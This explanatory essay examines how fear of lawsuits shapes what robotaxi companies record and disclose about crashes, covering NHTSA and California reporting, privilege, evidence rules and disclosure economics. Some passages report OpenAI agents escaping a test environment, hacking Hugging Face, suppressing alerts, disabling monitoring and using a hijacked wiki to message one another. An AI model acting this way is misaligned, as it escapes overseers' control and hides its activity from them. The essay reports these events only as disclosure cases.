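# How the threat of litigation distorts the public record of autonomous-system failures

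## How a crash becomes a public record, and who can use it against the company

The incident record of self-driving cars is everything the public or a researcher can learn about their failures from company reports, regulators' files, police reports, court exhibits and press accounts. In the United States, the companies write most of the first-hand accounts, largely because since 2021 a federal order has required them to report certain crashes. Regulators, prosecutors and injured people can use these documents against the company that wrote them. A company that expects this may write less down, file less, or ask the regulator to keep part of a filing confidential.

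The record is still small. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), and since 2021 they have reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths. With so few serious cases, a missing or misleading report can noticeably change what the record shows.

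### Automated driving and driver assistance

US regulators use the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS) and do the whole driving task. A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person but works only in set conditions, such as on certain streets or in certain weather, while a Level 5 system works everywhere. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel runs on a Level 4 system. Level 2 driver assistance, which millions of private cars have, also steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise it the whole time.

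Vehicles with an ADS usually carry many sensors and send detailed data back to the company, so their makers can report a crash quickly and fully. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and many of them record little. The federal regulator warns on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that their manufacturers may hear of a crash late or never. After a Level 2 crash, the manufacturer can also argue that the driver should have been watching, which it can't do when an ADS vehicle crashes with nobody in the driver's seat.

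### Who regulates what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator that polices safety defects in vehicles. It can demand information, investigate, seek fines and press for recalls. Its Standing General Order names the companies, called "reporting entities", that must file a report when a crash involving an ADS or Level 2 system meets certain criteria.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body, investigates selected accidents to establish their probable cause and publishes recommendations, but it cannot fine a company, order a recall or take a car off the road. Lawmakers still take its findings seriously. Senator Markey's office (2026) cited an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car as grounds to doubt the industry's assurance that its vehicles ignore dangerous advice from remote staff.

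States grant companies permission to operate. California matters most here because most of the reported ADS crashes have happened there. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. A company that wants to charge fares also needs the DMV's deployment permit, according to the CPUC's page *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Other states can be much less strict. States compete for the industry by loosening their rules, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology that argues for a system closer to aviation's.

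### One collision, from the street to the courthouse

Suppose a driverless robotaxi carrying one passenger turns right across a bike lane in San Francisco at 9.40 on a Tuesday evening and knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist breaks a collarbone and leaves in an ambulance. The collision, the company and its internal practices are fictional, but the filing rules are real.

The car's own log is the earliest account of a crash. It holds the camera and lidar data, the software's classification of each object, and the commands sent to the brakes and steering. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules adopted in April 2026, requires a separate recorder to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and requires that data to be kept for three years. It sets no such minimum for the seconds after impact, which can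 matter a great deal. In 2023, a robotaxi operated by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian and then dragged her. At this stage, only company staff can read the log.

A person gets involved within a minute or so. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any one time in February 2026, including a US-based Event Response Team that handles the aftermath of collisions, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Its fleet had about 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In the invented case, an agent on such a team looks through the car's cameras, talks to the passenger, answers a police officer's questions and sends for a tow truck. The agent's notes and the call recording are the first human account inside the company, and they too stay there.

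By ten o'clock engineers have opened an incident chat channel and are replaying the log. One of them writes that the software lost track of the bicycle behind a parked van, and that the same thing happened in simulation in March. For safety, this may be the most useful sentence anyone writes about the crash. It would also help a plaintiff's lawyer, because it suggests that the company knew of the problem and kept the cars running.

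A company lawyer then joins the channel because of two legal rules, discovery and privilege. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, including internal messages. Privilege is a legal right to withhold certain communications from discovery, chiefly those with lawyers. If the lawyer asks the engineers to telephone one another instead of typing, less of their later discussion is written down. If the lawyer asks them to address their analysis to the legal department, the company may be able to withhold it from outsiders.

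The company must then report the crash to NHTSA, within five days because an ambulance took the cyclist to hospital. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a filing that justifies the cost of the order, most reporting entities now have set procedures and trained employees for this work. Much of the form consists of structured fields, but a reader learns what happened from the narrative, a free-text account of the moments before, during and after the crash. An engineer might write there that the system lost track of a cyclist and turned into the bike lane. After legal review, the sentence might read that a cyclist and the vehicle made contact during a right turn. Both versions are true, but a researcher can learn how the system failed only from the engineer's.

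NHTSA's defect investigators read the full report, while the public gets a spreadsheet that the agency updates monthly. The spreadsheet reproduces the companies' entries as submitted, except that NHTSA removes personal details, the day of the month and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. The agency also redacts what the company claims as confidential business information, meaning material whose release would harm it commercially. NHTSA's current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), allows that claim for only three fields, one of which is the narrative. NHTSA says most companies also contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, but those conversations do not appear in the spreadsheet, which contains only the formal reports.

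The company must then send the same report in full to the California DMV, which can also ask for camera footage and plots of speed and distance. If the car was in passenger service, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires the company to send the commission an unredacted copy as well. The decision also requires operators to list individual incidents every quarter and to state whether they paid anyone involved and, if known, how much. A regulator's file can therefore record a settlement even where the parties have agreed to keep it confidential. That record may not become public, however, because Cruise and Waymo had claimed confidentiality for some of their data on trips, incidents and complaints, and the commission put off ruling on those claims.

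The police officer at the scene has no driver to interview, so the police report rests on accounts from the cyclist, the passenger, any bystanders and whatever the remote agent offers over the phone. In California, the people involved, their insurers and their lawyers can get a copy, but other people generally cannot. If an officer had seen the illegal turn, there could also be a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which police in the state have been able to issue since July 2026. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV.

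Meanwhile, a bystander has posted a video, and a local reporter has called the press office. For the first few weeks, the video and a short company statement may be all the public has. Regulators sometimes depend on the same material. According to the California State Assembly, until the 2026 rules the DMV learned of robotaxis stuck in traffic only from social media and news reports. A news story also counts as "notice" under the federal order, so the company's deadline to report can start running before anyone there has verified the facts.

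Seven months later the cyclist sues. The complaint is a public document, and it can quote the narrative from NHTSA's spreadsheet if the company did not have it redacted. In discovery the cyclist's lawyers ask for the log, the video, the agent's notes and the chat messages. The company hands over some of this, claims privilege for the exchanges with its lawyers, and asks the judge to keep the technical material out of public view. If the case settles, as most civil cases do, the documents will probably stay with the lawyers. If it goes to trial, the engineer's remark about the parked van may appear as an exhibit, perhaps years after the company stopped using the software that caused the crash.

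### What the company stands to lose

The company's most predictable worry is a claim for the injury itself. The cyclist can allege negligence in how the company ran its service, or product liability if the car or its software was defective. Before the California DMV lets a company deploy, the company must prove that it could pay a judgment in such a case, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. A large firm can easily afford to pay for one broken collarbone. Evidence that the company knew of a defect affecting the whole fleet is more dangerous, because later plaintiffs can use it too.

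Regulators can seek civil penalties from a company that fails to answer the federal order on time, fully or truthfully. The penalties run up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. A pattern of crashes can also lead to a recall. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of the robotaxi developer Avride after identifying 16 crashes, and by August the company had filed a recall covering 223 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Such a recall is mostly a software update, so it may harm the company less than the public admission of a defect, which plaintiffs can cite.

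A robotaxi company probably fears losing its permit most, since that stops the business outright. The California DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information, and on 30 days' notice if it has submitted anything incorrect or misleading. The California State Assembly counted only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, that the DMV had acted against. Suspension and revocation used to be the agency's only formal tools, but it can now also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). These milder sanctions are easier to use. Companies may become more candid because a bad report no longer threatens the whole business, or more guarded because the agency will act more often, and it is hard to predict which.

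Criminal charges are rarer, and they tend to concern what people did with the record, such as making false statements to a federal agency or destroying evidence, more than the crash itself. Shareholders may also sue if the share price falls and they can argue that executives misled them about safety. In such a case the injury is almost incidental, and the evidence is the difference between what managers knew and what they told investors.

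A company that fears the cyclist's lawyer has a reason to leave details out of its report, but fear of a prosecutor or the DMV gives it a reason to write a complete one. It may also want to avoid bad publicity or protect trade secrets, regardless of any lawsuit, so it is difficult to tell from a vague narrative alone why the company left details out.

### Four ways the record can go wrong

The main difficulty is that the party with the best data is also the likely defendant. After an ordinary collision, each driver knows part of what happened, and neither knows much more than the other. After the San Francisco collision, the cyclist remembers a white car and the passenger was looking at a phone, while the company can replay the whole event from several angles and see what the software computed at each instant. Issues in Science and Technology points out that such evidence makes causes faster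 to find than in an air crash. However, only those who hold the data can use it to find causes this quickly.

Information about a crash can be lost at four points before it reaches the public record. The first is *not recording*, when the data or analysis is never created, so no later disclosure rule can recover it. This can happen unintentionally, as when a Level 2 car has a poor data recorder, or on purpose, as when engineers have learned to discuss causes only by telephone.

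*Not reporting* means the company knows of an event and files nothing. Often it has no duty to file, because the federal order covers crashes but not near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), sensor failures or system shutdowns. In other cases, a company may interpret the reporting criteria narrowly. Either way, nothing in the spreadsheet shows that an event is missing, so a researcher will notice only if a police report, a video or a lawsuit reveals it.

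*Reporting incompletely* is harder to judge, because everything in the report may be accurate. Cruise's crash report after the 2023 collision left out the dragging. But an early report can also contain little because the company does not yet know much. NHTSA requires companies to update a report when they receive new information, but does not require them to look for it.

*Withholding from the public* happens last, after the regulator has the full text. Issues in Science and Technology notes that Tesla's incident summaries in NHTSA's database are redacted. The omission is at least visible, so a researcher can count the redacted fields for each company. NHTSA's investigators can still find the defect, but rival developers cannot learn from it and nobody outside the agency can check its work.

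## Why a company that may be sued gains from saying less

A company has to file its crash report within days, before it knows whether the injured person will sue or whether anyone will compare the report with the car's log. It can still estimate how much money a candid sentence might cost it. In the hypothetical San Francisco collision, an engineer wrote that the software had lost track of the bicycle behind a parked van and had made the same mistake in simulation in March. The company can include that in the report's narrative or leave it out.

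### What candor costs

Suppose that disclosing a fact in a report raises the company's chance of losing a lawsuit by d, and that losing means paying damages of L. Disclosure then costs the company dL on average. If the company leaves the fact out, a regulator notices the omission with probability q, which costs the company F, so omission costs qF on average. A company that cares only about money will omit the fact when qF is less than dL.

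Whether omission saves the company money depends heavily on F. Suppose the candid report raises the chance of losing from 40% to 70%, so that d is 0.3, and L is $10 million, which is a lot for a broken collarbone but not for a serious injury. Candor then adds $3 million to the expected loss. If the only sanction for an omission is a $2 million fine, the company saves money by omitting the fact even when the regulator is certain to notice. If the sanction is the loss of a business worth $500 million, omission saves money only if q is below 0.6%.

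The federal penalties for breaking the crash-reporting order lie somewhere in between. At $27,874 a day, a single violation takes 108 days to reach $3 million. If the regulator notices only one omission in ten, the penalty has to be $30 million to deter the company, which takes almost three years to accumulate. The maximum of about $139 million would deter the company at any detection rate above roughly 2%, but a company is unlikely to expect the maximum for one incomplete report.

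The comparison assumes that the regulator notices the omission only after the injured person's case is over. If the plaintiff learns of it in time to use it, the company pays the penalty and also loses what it hoped to save. Omission then saves money only when qF is less than (1 − q)dL, and in the example even the $2 million fine is enough to deter it once the chance of exposure passes 60%. A company that has left something out therefore has a reason to settle early, before the plaintiff's lawyers find the omission.

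This reasoning applies to omissions that break a rule, but a report can be vague without breaking one. A narrative saying that a cyclist and the vehicle "made contact during a right turn" is true, and probably no regulator would fine a company for it. F is then close to zero, so even a small legal advantage makes the vaguer wording worthwhile. Heavier penalties should therefore reduce false or missing reports more than they reduce vague ones.

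Nobody at a robotaxi company is likely to work out qF before filing a form, and the comparison leaves out much that people there do consider. Customers and city officials may forgive a crash more easily than a cover-up. If a report misleads NHTSA and DMV staff, they will trust the company's next one less. Cruise lost far more through the collapse of its robotaxi business than it paid in penalties after the 2023 dragging. A startup that may not exist in three years has less reason to protect these relationships.

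People within the company also have their own interests. An engineer may keep quiet for fear of being blamed, whatever the company would prefer. A lawyer whose job is to limit claims may see little benefit in a detailed narrative, since any safety gain goes to another department. But a manager who signs a false federal filing risks a criminal conviction, which no saving to the company can make up for. These personal concerns could easily outweigh the company's financial interest and lead to either less disclosure or more.

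### Why silence does not give the company away

In theory, keeping quiet should not help a company. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that companies will disclose even unflattering information if outsiders treat silence as bad news. Suppose five robotaxi companies have injury rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per million miles, and a city wants to admit the safest. If all five say nothing, the city can only assume the average, 3, so the best company publishes its rate. The average among the other four is 3.5, so the companies at 2 and 3 now have a reason to publish too, and then so does the company at 4. Only the company at 5 stays silent, and the city can infer that it is the worst.

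Economists call this process unraveling. It happens only if the companies have the information and outsiders know that they have it. Outsiders must also be able to verify whatever a company publishes, and be suspicious enough when it publishes nothing. Finally, publishing must do the company little harm, which is not the case if plaintiffs can use the figures. The company with a rate of 3 may let the city think the worst rather than strengthen several lawsuits against it. The city then cannot tell whether a company is silent because its record is bad or because its lawyer is cautious.

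Unraveling also stops if some companies do not know how dangerous their products are. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled firms that decide whether to pay to learn how much harm their products cause. When a firm says nothing, customers cannot tell whether it is ignorant or hiding something, so they assume a level of harm between what they would expect in each case. A firm that has learned bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for an ignorant one.

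A simplified version illustrates the size of this effect. It assumes that a fixed share of firms have not measured their product's harm and that expected harm is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If one firm in ten has not measured it, informed firms stay silent when their figure is above about 76, so roughly a quarter of them hide what they know. If half the firms have not measured it, the cutoff falls to about 59 and roughly two-fifths of informed firms stay silent.

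An innocent firm would like to prove that it has nothing to hide, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can verify that a firm doesn't know something. The state is better able to verify this because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

Outsiders may be able to infer little from a company's silence, as an incident at the AI company OpenAI shows. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, 2026, although its leadership had known for weeks, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026), which cites Reuters. During those weeks, nobody outside OpenAI could tell from its silence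 whether it knew about the takeover.

Robotaxi reports are just as hard to verify, because readers of the public spreadsheet cannot check a company's reassuring account against the car's log. A careful company that writes "the vehicle was stationary" gets no more credit than a careless one that writes the same, so it has less to gain from being open.

People also tend to trust silence too much. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with 324 subjects. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it, and this earned them more because receivers guessed too high.

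The subjects played 45 rounds, and their behavior settled into full disclosure only when the experimenters told everyone the true number after each round. Telling subjects late in the session how often senders had revealed each number was not enough. A local official or a newspaper reader rarely finds out what a redacted narrative contained, so they get almost none of the feedback that taught the subjects to distrust silence. Guessing numbers is very different from reading crash reports, though, and a plaintiff's lawyer or a defect investigator is more suspicious than most readers.

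### How a duty to disclose can weaken the motive to learn

Polinsky and Shavell accept that, if what companies know is fixed, requiring them to disclose bad news is better than letting them choose. But they object that the requirement may reduce how much companies know, because a firm that must publish whatever it finds has less reason to look.

Suppose a safety study costs $1 million and is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Good news adds $3 million to profits, and bad news takes away $2 million if the company has to publish it. A company that can bury a bad result expects to gain $1.5 million before the cost of the study, so it goes ahead. A company that must publish either result expects to gain only $0.5 million before that cost, so it skips the study. The gap is wider in the full model, because under voluntary disclosure customers also suspect a firm that has done no study, which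 gives it another reason to do one. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which is better.

For robotaxis, the argument applies to analysis more than to data. The cars record their sensor data anyway, but analysis is expensive because engineers must replay the crash, vary it in simulation and check whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere in the fleet. NHTSA does not require this work, so a company can limit what it must report by investigating less.

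Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, see the same danger in laws on AI models. If a company has to report only what emerges from a risk assessment, and nobody sets minimum standards for the assessment, the company gains by doing a poor one or none. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend setting minimum standards. Polinsky and Shavell likewise accept that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. The government does specify tests in a few narrow cases, for example by requiring bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but it rarely knows enough to specify every useful test.

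The model is weaker as evidence about lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell find the same results where firms are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. But the courts in their model set the standard of care perfectly and firms always meet it, so firms never lose a case and a candid report cannot hurt them in court. Real juries make mistakes, and a report can help persuade them that a company was careless. Adding that risk to the model would probably make firms still more reluctant to investigate. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, disclosure rules make no difference in the model because customers expect full compensation and ignore the danger.

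### Secret settlements and product safety

A company can also keep information from later plaintiffs by settling earlier suits in secret. In *Secrecy and Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum (2005) modeled how this affects the product itself. In their model, a firm sells a product for two periods without knowing at first how safe it is. By the end of the first period, the firm has learned the true injury rate from complaints, while each injured customer knows only about their own case. The firm then decides whether to keep the design or pay for a new one.

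Confidential settlements make it harder for injured people to find one another and share evidence, so fewer of them can prove that the product caused the harm. The company's legal costs fall, and it keeps some designs that it would otherwise have replaced. The effect is clearest for bystanders, such as the cyclist, because the company bears their losses only when their claims succeed. Suppose a defect will cause $30 million of harm to people on the street, and a fix costs $20 million. If the victims can prove 80% of their losses, the company faces $24 million in claims and pays for the fix. If secrecy cuts the provable share to 50%, it faces $15 million in claims and leaves the defect in place.

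Secrecy also loses the firm some customers, because those who know that it settles confidentially cannot judge how safe its products are. Safer products lose the most sales, because they are priced higher and customers are warier of a high price when they cannot check that the product is safe enough to justify it. Secrecy therefore lowers the average safety of the products sold, even if it does not weaken lawsuits.

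For this reason, Daughety and Reinganum find that a firm may pay an outside auditor to prove its openness, provided that the audit is cheap and secrecy would not have helped much in court. They also observe that few firms, if any, do so. This may be because customers are less wary than the model assumes, which would fit the laboratory results of Jin and colleagues. A robotaxi passenger has probably never wondered how the company settles its lawsuits, and the cyclist never chose the product.

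### Whether a record of failures helps or hurts in court

So far d has been positive, meaning that a candid report hurts the company, but it can also be negative. If the log shows that the cyclist ran a red light, the company will want the jury to see the whole log. Good records can also help in negligence cases more generally, because the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A company that can document how it investigated and fixed earlier faults can answer that charge better than one with no records.

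Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, disagreed on this point in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The Future Society wanted a national database of AI incidents, and Jeanmarie proposed requiring companies to report the gravest events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reports of near misses and operational failures could be voluntary.

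Thierer warned that sweeping reporting requirements would burden companies and collect information of little use, and he preferred to focus on critical incidents. He also said that reporting could expose companies to litigation, and that a proposal with that effect would be unlikely to be adopted. Jeanmarie replied that a well-designed system lowers the risk of litigation, because a company that joined industry-wide monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements would have "documented evidence of due diligence" to show a court.

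Both could be right, depending on what the company does after it files the report. If the robotaxi company had reported the lost bicycle in March and corrected the software in April, the report would help it defend itself over a crash in June. If it had reported the fault and kept the cars running unchanged, the same report would prove that it knew about the fault. Jeanmarie assumes that the company made the improvements. But many faults take months to fix, and a company with many open problems has good reason to worry about a dated record of them.

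This worry applies more to the voluntary part of the proposal. A near miss has no victim, so reporting it creates no liability at first, but the report can become evidence that the company knew of the problem once a similar failure injures someone. A company can also get most of the diligence benefit by reading other companies' reports without filing its own. Careful companies might still want everyone to report. Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, told Bloomberg Government that without good statistics, the public blames careful companies for the harm done by the least responsible company in the industry.

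Neither Thierer nor Jeanmarie cited actual cases, but OpenAI has since provided one. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Arnold and Llerena, state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report this. They warned that same month that companies that volunteered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI later published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026), with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models.

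California sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The attorney general also cited the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI responded that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem.

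Thierer's concern looks justified here, but withholding information also gave the state material for its case. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its tests. A lawyer could reasonably advise the next company not to publish reports of its failures or assurances about its controls.

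The case is only weeks old, so nobody knows how much any of these statements will hurt the company. Unlike an injured cyclist's claim, it also involves a state enforcing its laws after a very public incident. Outsiders had already exposed both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki by the time OpenAI published its framework, so the company had less to protect by staying quiet.

### Telling a legal motive from other motives

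Fear of a lawsuit, fear of bad publicity and the wish to protect trade secrets can all lead a company to redact the same crash narrative, but across many crashes they should lead to different patterns of redaction. A company worried about lawsuits has the most reason to redact when its car may be at fault and someone is hurt. When a drunk driver hits its stationary car from behind, a full account helps its defense. A company protecting a secret about how its software tracks bicycles should redact both narratives, because the secret is equally valuable in either case.

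Selective redaction points fairly clearly to a legal or publicity motive. Blanket redaction is harder to interpret. A good lawyer might recommend it because redacting only the worst crashes would reveal which ones they are.

The details a company leaves out can also help show why it left them out. A company worried about lawsuits would probably cut statements about cause, earlier warnings and later fixes. A company worried about publicity would be more concerned with the injuries, or with the fact that the victim was a child, even if it was blameless. A company protecting trade secrets would probably cut technical details but keep the account of what happened to the people involved.

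The motives should also fade at different times. Once a video of the crash has spread, a company that feared only embarrassment has little reason to withhold the facts, but one that fears a lawsuit may say even less, because a suit is now more likely. It should become less cautious when the last claim settles or the time limit for suing expires. A company protecting a trade secret has reason to stay quiet until rivals catch up or it replaces the technology.

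A change in the law would be the best test of why companies say little. If a state barred plaintiffs from using crash reports in court but still published them, a company that had feared lawsuits should write fuller narratives, while one that had feared headlines or rivals should not. If the state stopped publishing the reports but let plaintiffs obtain them, the pattern should reverse. Neither change would much affect a company afraid of losing its permit, since the DMV would still read every report. That company should respond to how harshly the DMV treats the crashes it learns about.

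Some reports lack detail because the person filling in the form was rushed or badly trained. That person would probably leave out facts that help the company about as often as facts that hurt it. If a comparison with the logs shows that nearly all the missing facts would have hurt the company in a lawsuit, carelessness probably doesn't explain the omissions.

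## How privilege, evidence rules and settlements shape what is written down

The engineer's chat message about the lost bicycle hurts the robotaxi company most if the cyclist's lawyers can obtain it in discovery and the judge lets a jury see it. Company lawyers can predict fairly well whether each will happen, and they advise engineers accordingly. Most of the rules below are federal, but states have their own versions, and a claim like the cyclist's could easily end up in state court.

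### Employees' words as evidence

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts statements by the opposing party, including those of a company's employees. The legal treatise chapter *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and admits to having been drinking. Many older cases excluded such a remark from a claim against the trucking company because the driver had no authority to speak for it. The federal rule allows the remark if it concerned a matter within the scope of the driver's job and the driver still worked there when making it.

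The engineer's message meets both conditions, and so would a remote agent's remark on a recorded call. The message qualifies even if the engineer was wrong or hadn't seen the evidence first-hand. This is a problem for good investigations, which produce many wrong guesses in their first hours. The company also can't use this rule to show the jury its own reassuring messages. California's state courts still broadly require that the employee had authority to speak for the company, so a jury there might never see the chat message. The cyclist's lawyers could still read it and question the engineer about it under oath.

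The car's log gets into evidence whether or not the company writes an analysis of it, so its easiest precaution is to keep the data and write as little as possible about what it means.

### Repairs, and the studies behind them

If a company fixes its software after a crash, a jury might conclude that the old version was defective. To avoid discouraging repairs, Rule 407 bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence or a product defect. According to *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, another treatise chapter, the rule covers new safety devices, design changes, revised warnings and company rules, and the dismissal of an employee. An update to the tracking software in the week after the collision would normally qualify.

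The official note to *Rule 407* lists purposes for which the jury may still hear about the repair, including to prove that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. If the company told the jury that no software could have tracked a bicycle behind a van, the cyclist's lawyers could introduce the update that did. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury. If the company had patched half its fleet in April and an unpatched car hit the cyclist in June, the rule would not exclude evidence of the April patch.

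The rule's most important gap for the incident record is that courts generally don't treat a post-accident review or study as a remedial measure. A jury may therefore read the analysis that led to an update without hearing about the update. This gives a cautious company reason to release the fix without writing down the analysis behind it. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) criticizes the rule for never defining which measures it covers, which leads courts to different results and makes it harder for a lawyer to tell engineers that a document is safe to write.

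State versions of the rule create further risks for manufacturers. California's courts do not apply the bar on evidence of later remedial measures to strict product liability claims. *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible to prove the defect. The Texas provision matters more to makers of privately owned Level 2 cars than to a robotaxi company that owns its fleet.

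### When a safety review counts as legal advice

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to what lower-level employees tell a company's lawyers, so an engineer's account to counsel can qualify. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared because a lawsuit is expected, including work by consultants the lawyers hire. This protection is weaker than the privilege because an opponent can overcome it by showing that they substantially need the material and cannot reasonably get an equivalent.

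Neither rule covers the underlying facts. The company must hand over the log, and the engineer must answer if asked whether the software lost track of the bicycle. But the company can withhold the explanation of why that happened and what would prevent it next time, which is what other developers would most like to read.

Crash investigations usually serve both safety and legal defense, and courts disagree about how to treat them. Federal courts in California ask which purpose is primary. In the leading recent example, the Ninth Circuit's *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025), a man injured in jail sought reports on 12 deaths in custody from the sheriff's Critical Incident Review Board. The board consisted of four commanders and the department's chief legal adviser. It reviewed training, tactics and policies, and recommended changes. The trial judge found that the board served several purposes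 besides legal advice and ordered the county to produce the reports.

The appeals court reversed, two to one. It held that advice on avoiding future liability is legal advice, and that a lawyer must find out what happened before giving it. On that reasoning, a robotaxi company could make a strong claim of privilege over nearly any review of a serious crash in which its lawyers take a real part. Judge Koh dissented, pointing out that some of the reports recorded no lawyer attending or speaking. Koh would have released them with the legal advice redacted.

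The board's legal purpose also affected which deaths it reviewed. California's state auditor found that the board did not review natural deaths, which made up about half of all deaths in the jails, partly because they carried little risk of a lawsuit. A robotaxi company that leaves its reviews to lawyers might neglect near misses for the same reason.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, reached a similar result in October 2025. A trial judge had ordered the utility FirstEnergy to give shareholders who were suing it two internal investigations that followed a federal corruption case. The appeals court overturned that order, according to *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *FirstEnergy Can Shield Internal Probes From Suing Investors* (2025) reports that both protections "clearly covered" the law firms' reports. The investors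 then asked the court to confirm that they could still question witnesses (Mealey's, *Investors Seek Clarification That Mandamus Grant Doesn’t Vacate Deposition Order*, 2025). Testimony is a poor substitute for a report because the investors' lawyers have to know what to ask.

### The same analysis, commissioned twice

Suppose the robotaxi company produces a 12-page root-cause analysis of the collision. It finds that the software stops predicting a bicycle's path once an obstacle has hidden it for two seconds, notes the March simulation, and recommends slower right turns until engineers retrain the model. The head of engineering might order this analysis under the company's normal procedure, or an outside law firm might hire a consultancy to write it in preparation for the cyclist's claim.

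| Who wants to read it | Ordered by the head of engineering | Ordered by outside counsel |
|---|---|---|
| The team that maintains the tracking software | Yes | Only if counsel shares it, and wide sharing weakens the claim of privilege |
| The cyclist's lawyers | Yes, in discovery | Probably not, though they can get the log and question the engineers |
| NHTSA and the California DMV | Yes, on request | The company can withhold the document but not the facts |
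| Lawyers for the next person injured | Yes, if they know to ask | Probably not |
| Researchers and rival developers | Only if it is published or becomes a public court exhibit | Only if the company gives up the privilege or loses it |

The company could commission two investigations, one by engineers to repair the software and one by lawyers to prepare its defense. After hackers breached the retailer Target in 2013, a court protected the lawyers' investigation from disclosure because a separate one existed for ordinary business purposes. But two investigations cost more than one, and the cyclist's lawyers could still obtain the engineers' findings.

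### The failed privilege for self-criticism

A privilege for honest self-examination would remove the need to route safety work through lawyers. Environmental Law Reporter (1995) traces the idea to *Bredice v. Doctor's Hospital* (1970), in which a dead patient's family sought the minutes of staff meetings reviewing the hospital's care. The argument for protecting such minutes is that people may stop looking for their mistakes if the results can be used against them, which resembles the reasoning behind Rule 407.

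Most courts have been unwilling to extend this "self-critical analysis" privilege to company safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), a case about the minutes of a cruise line's safety committee, the Ninth Circuit held that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover voluntary routine safety reviews, which companies have other reasons to carry out. That left some doubt about investigations after an accident, but the trial court in *Jewell v. Polar Tankers Inc. et al* refused to protect one.

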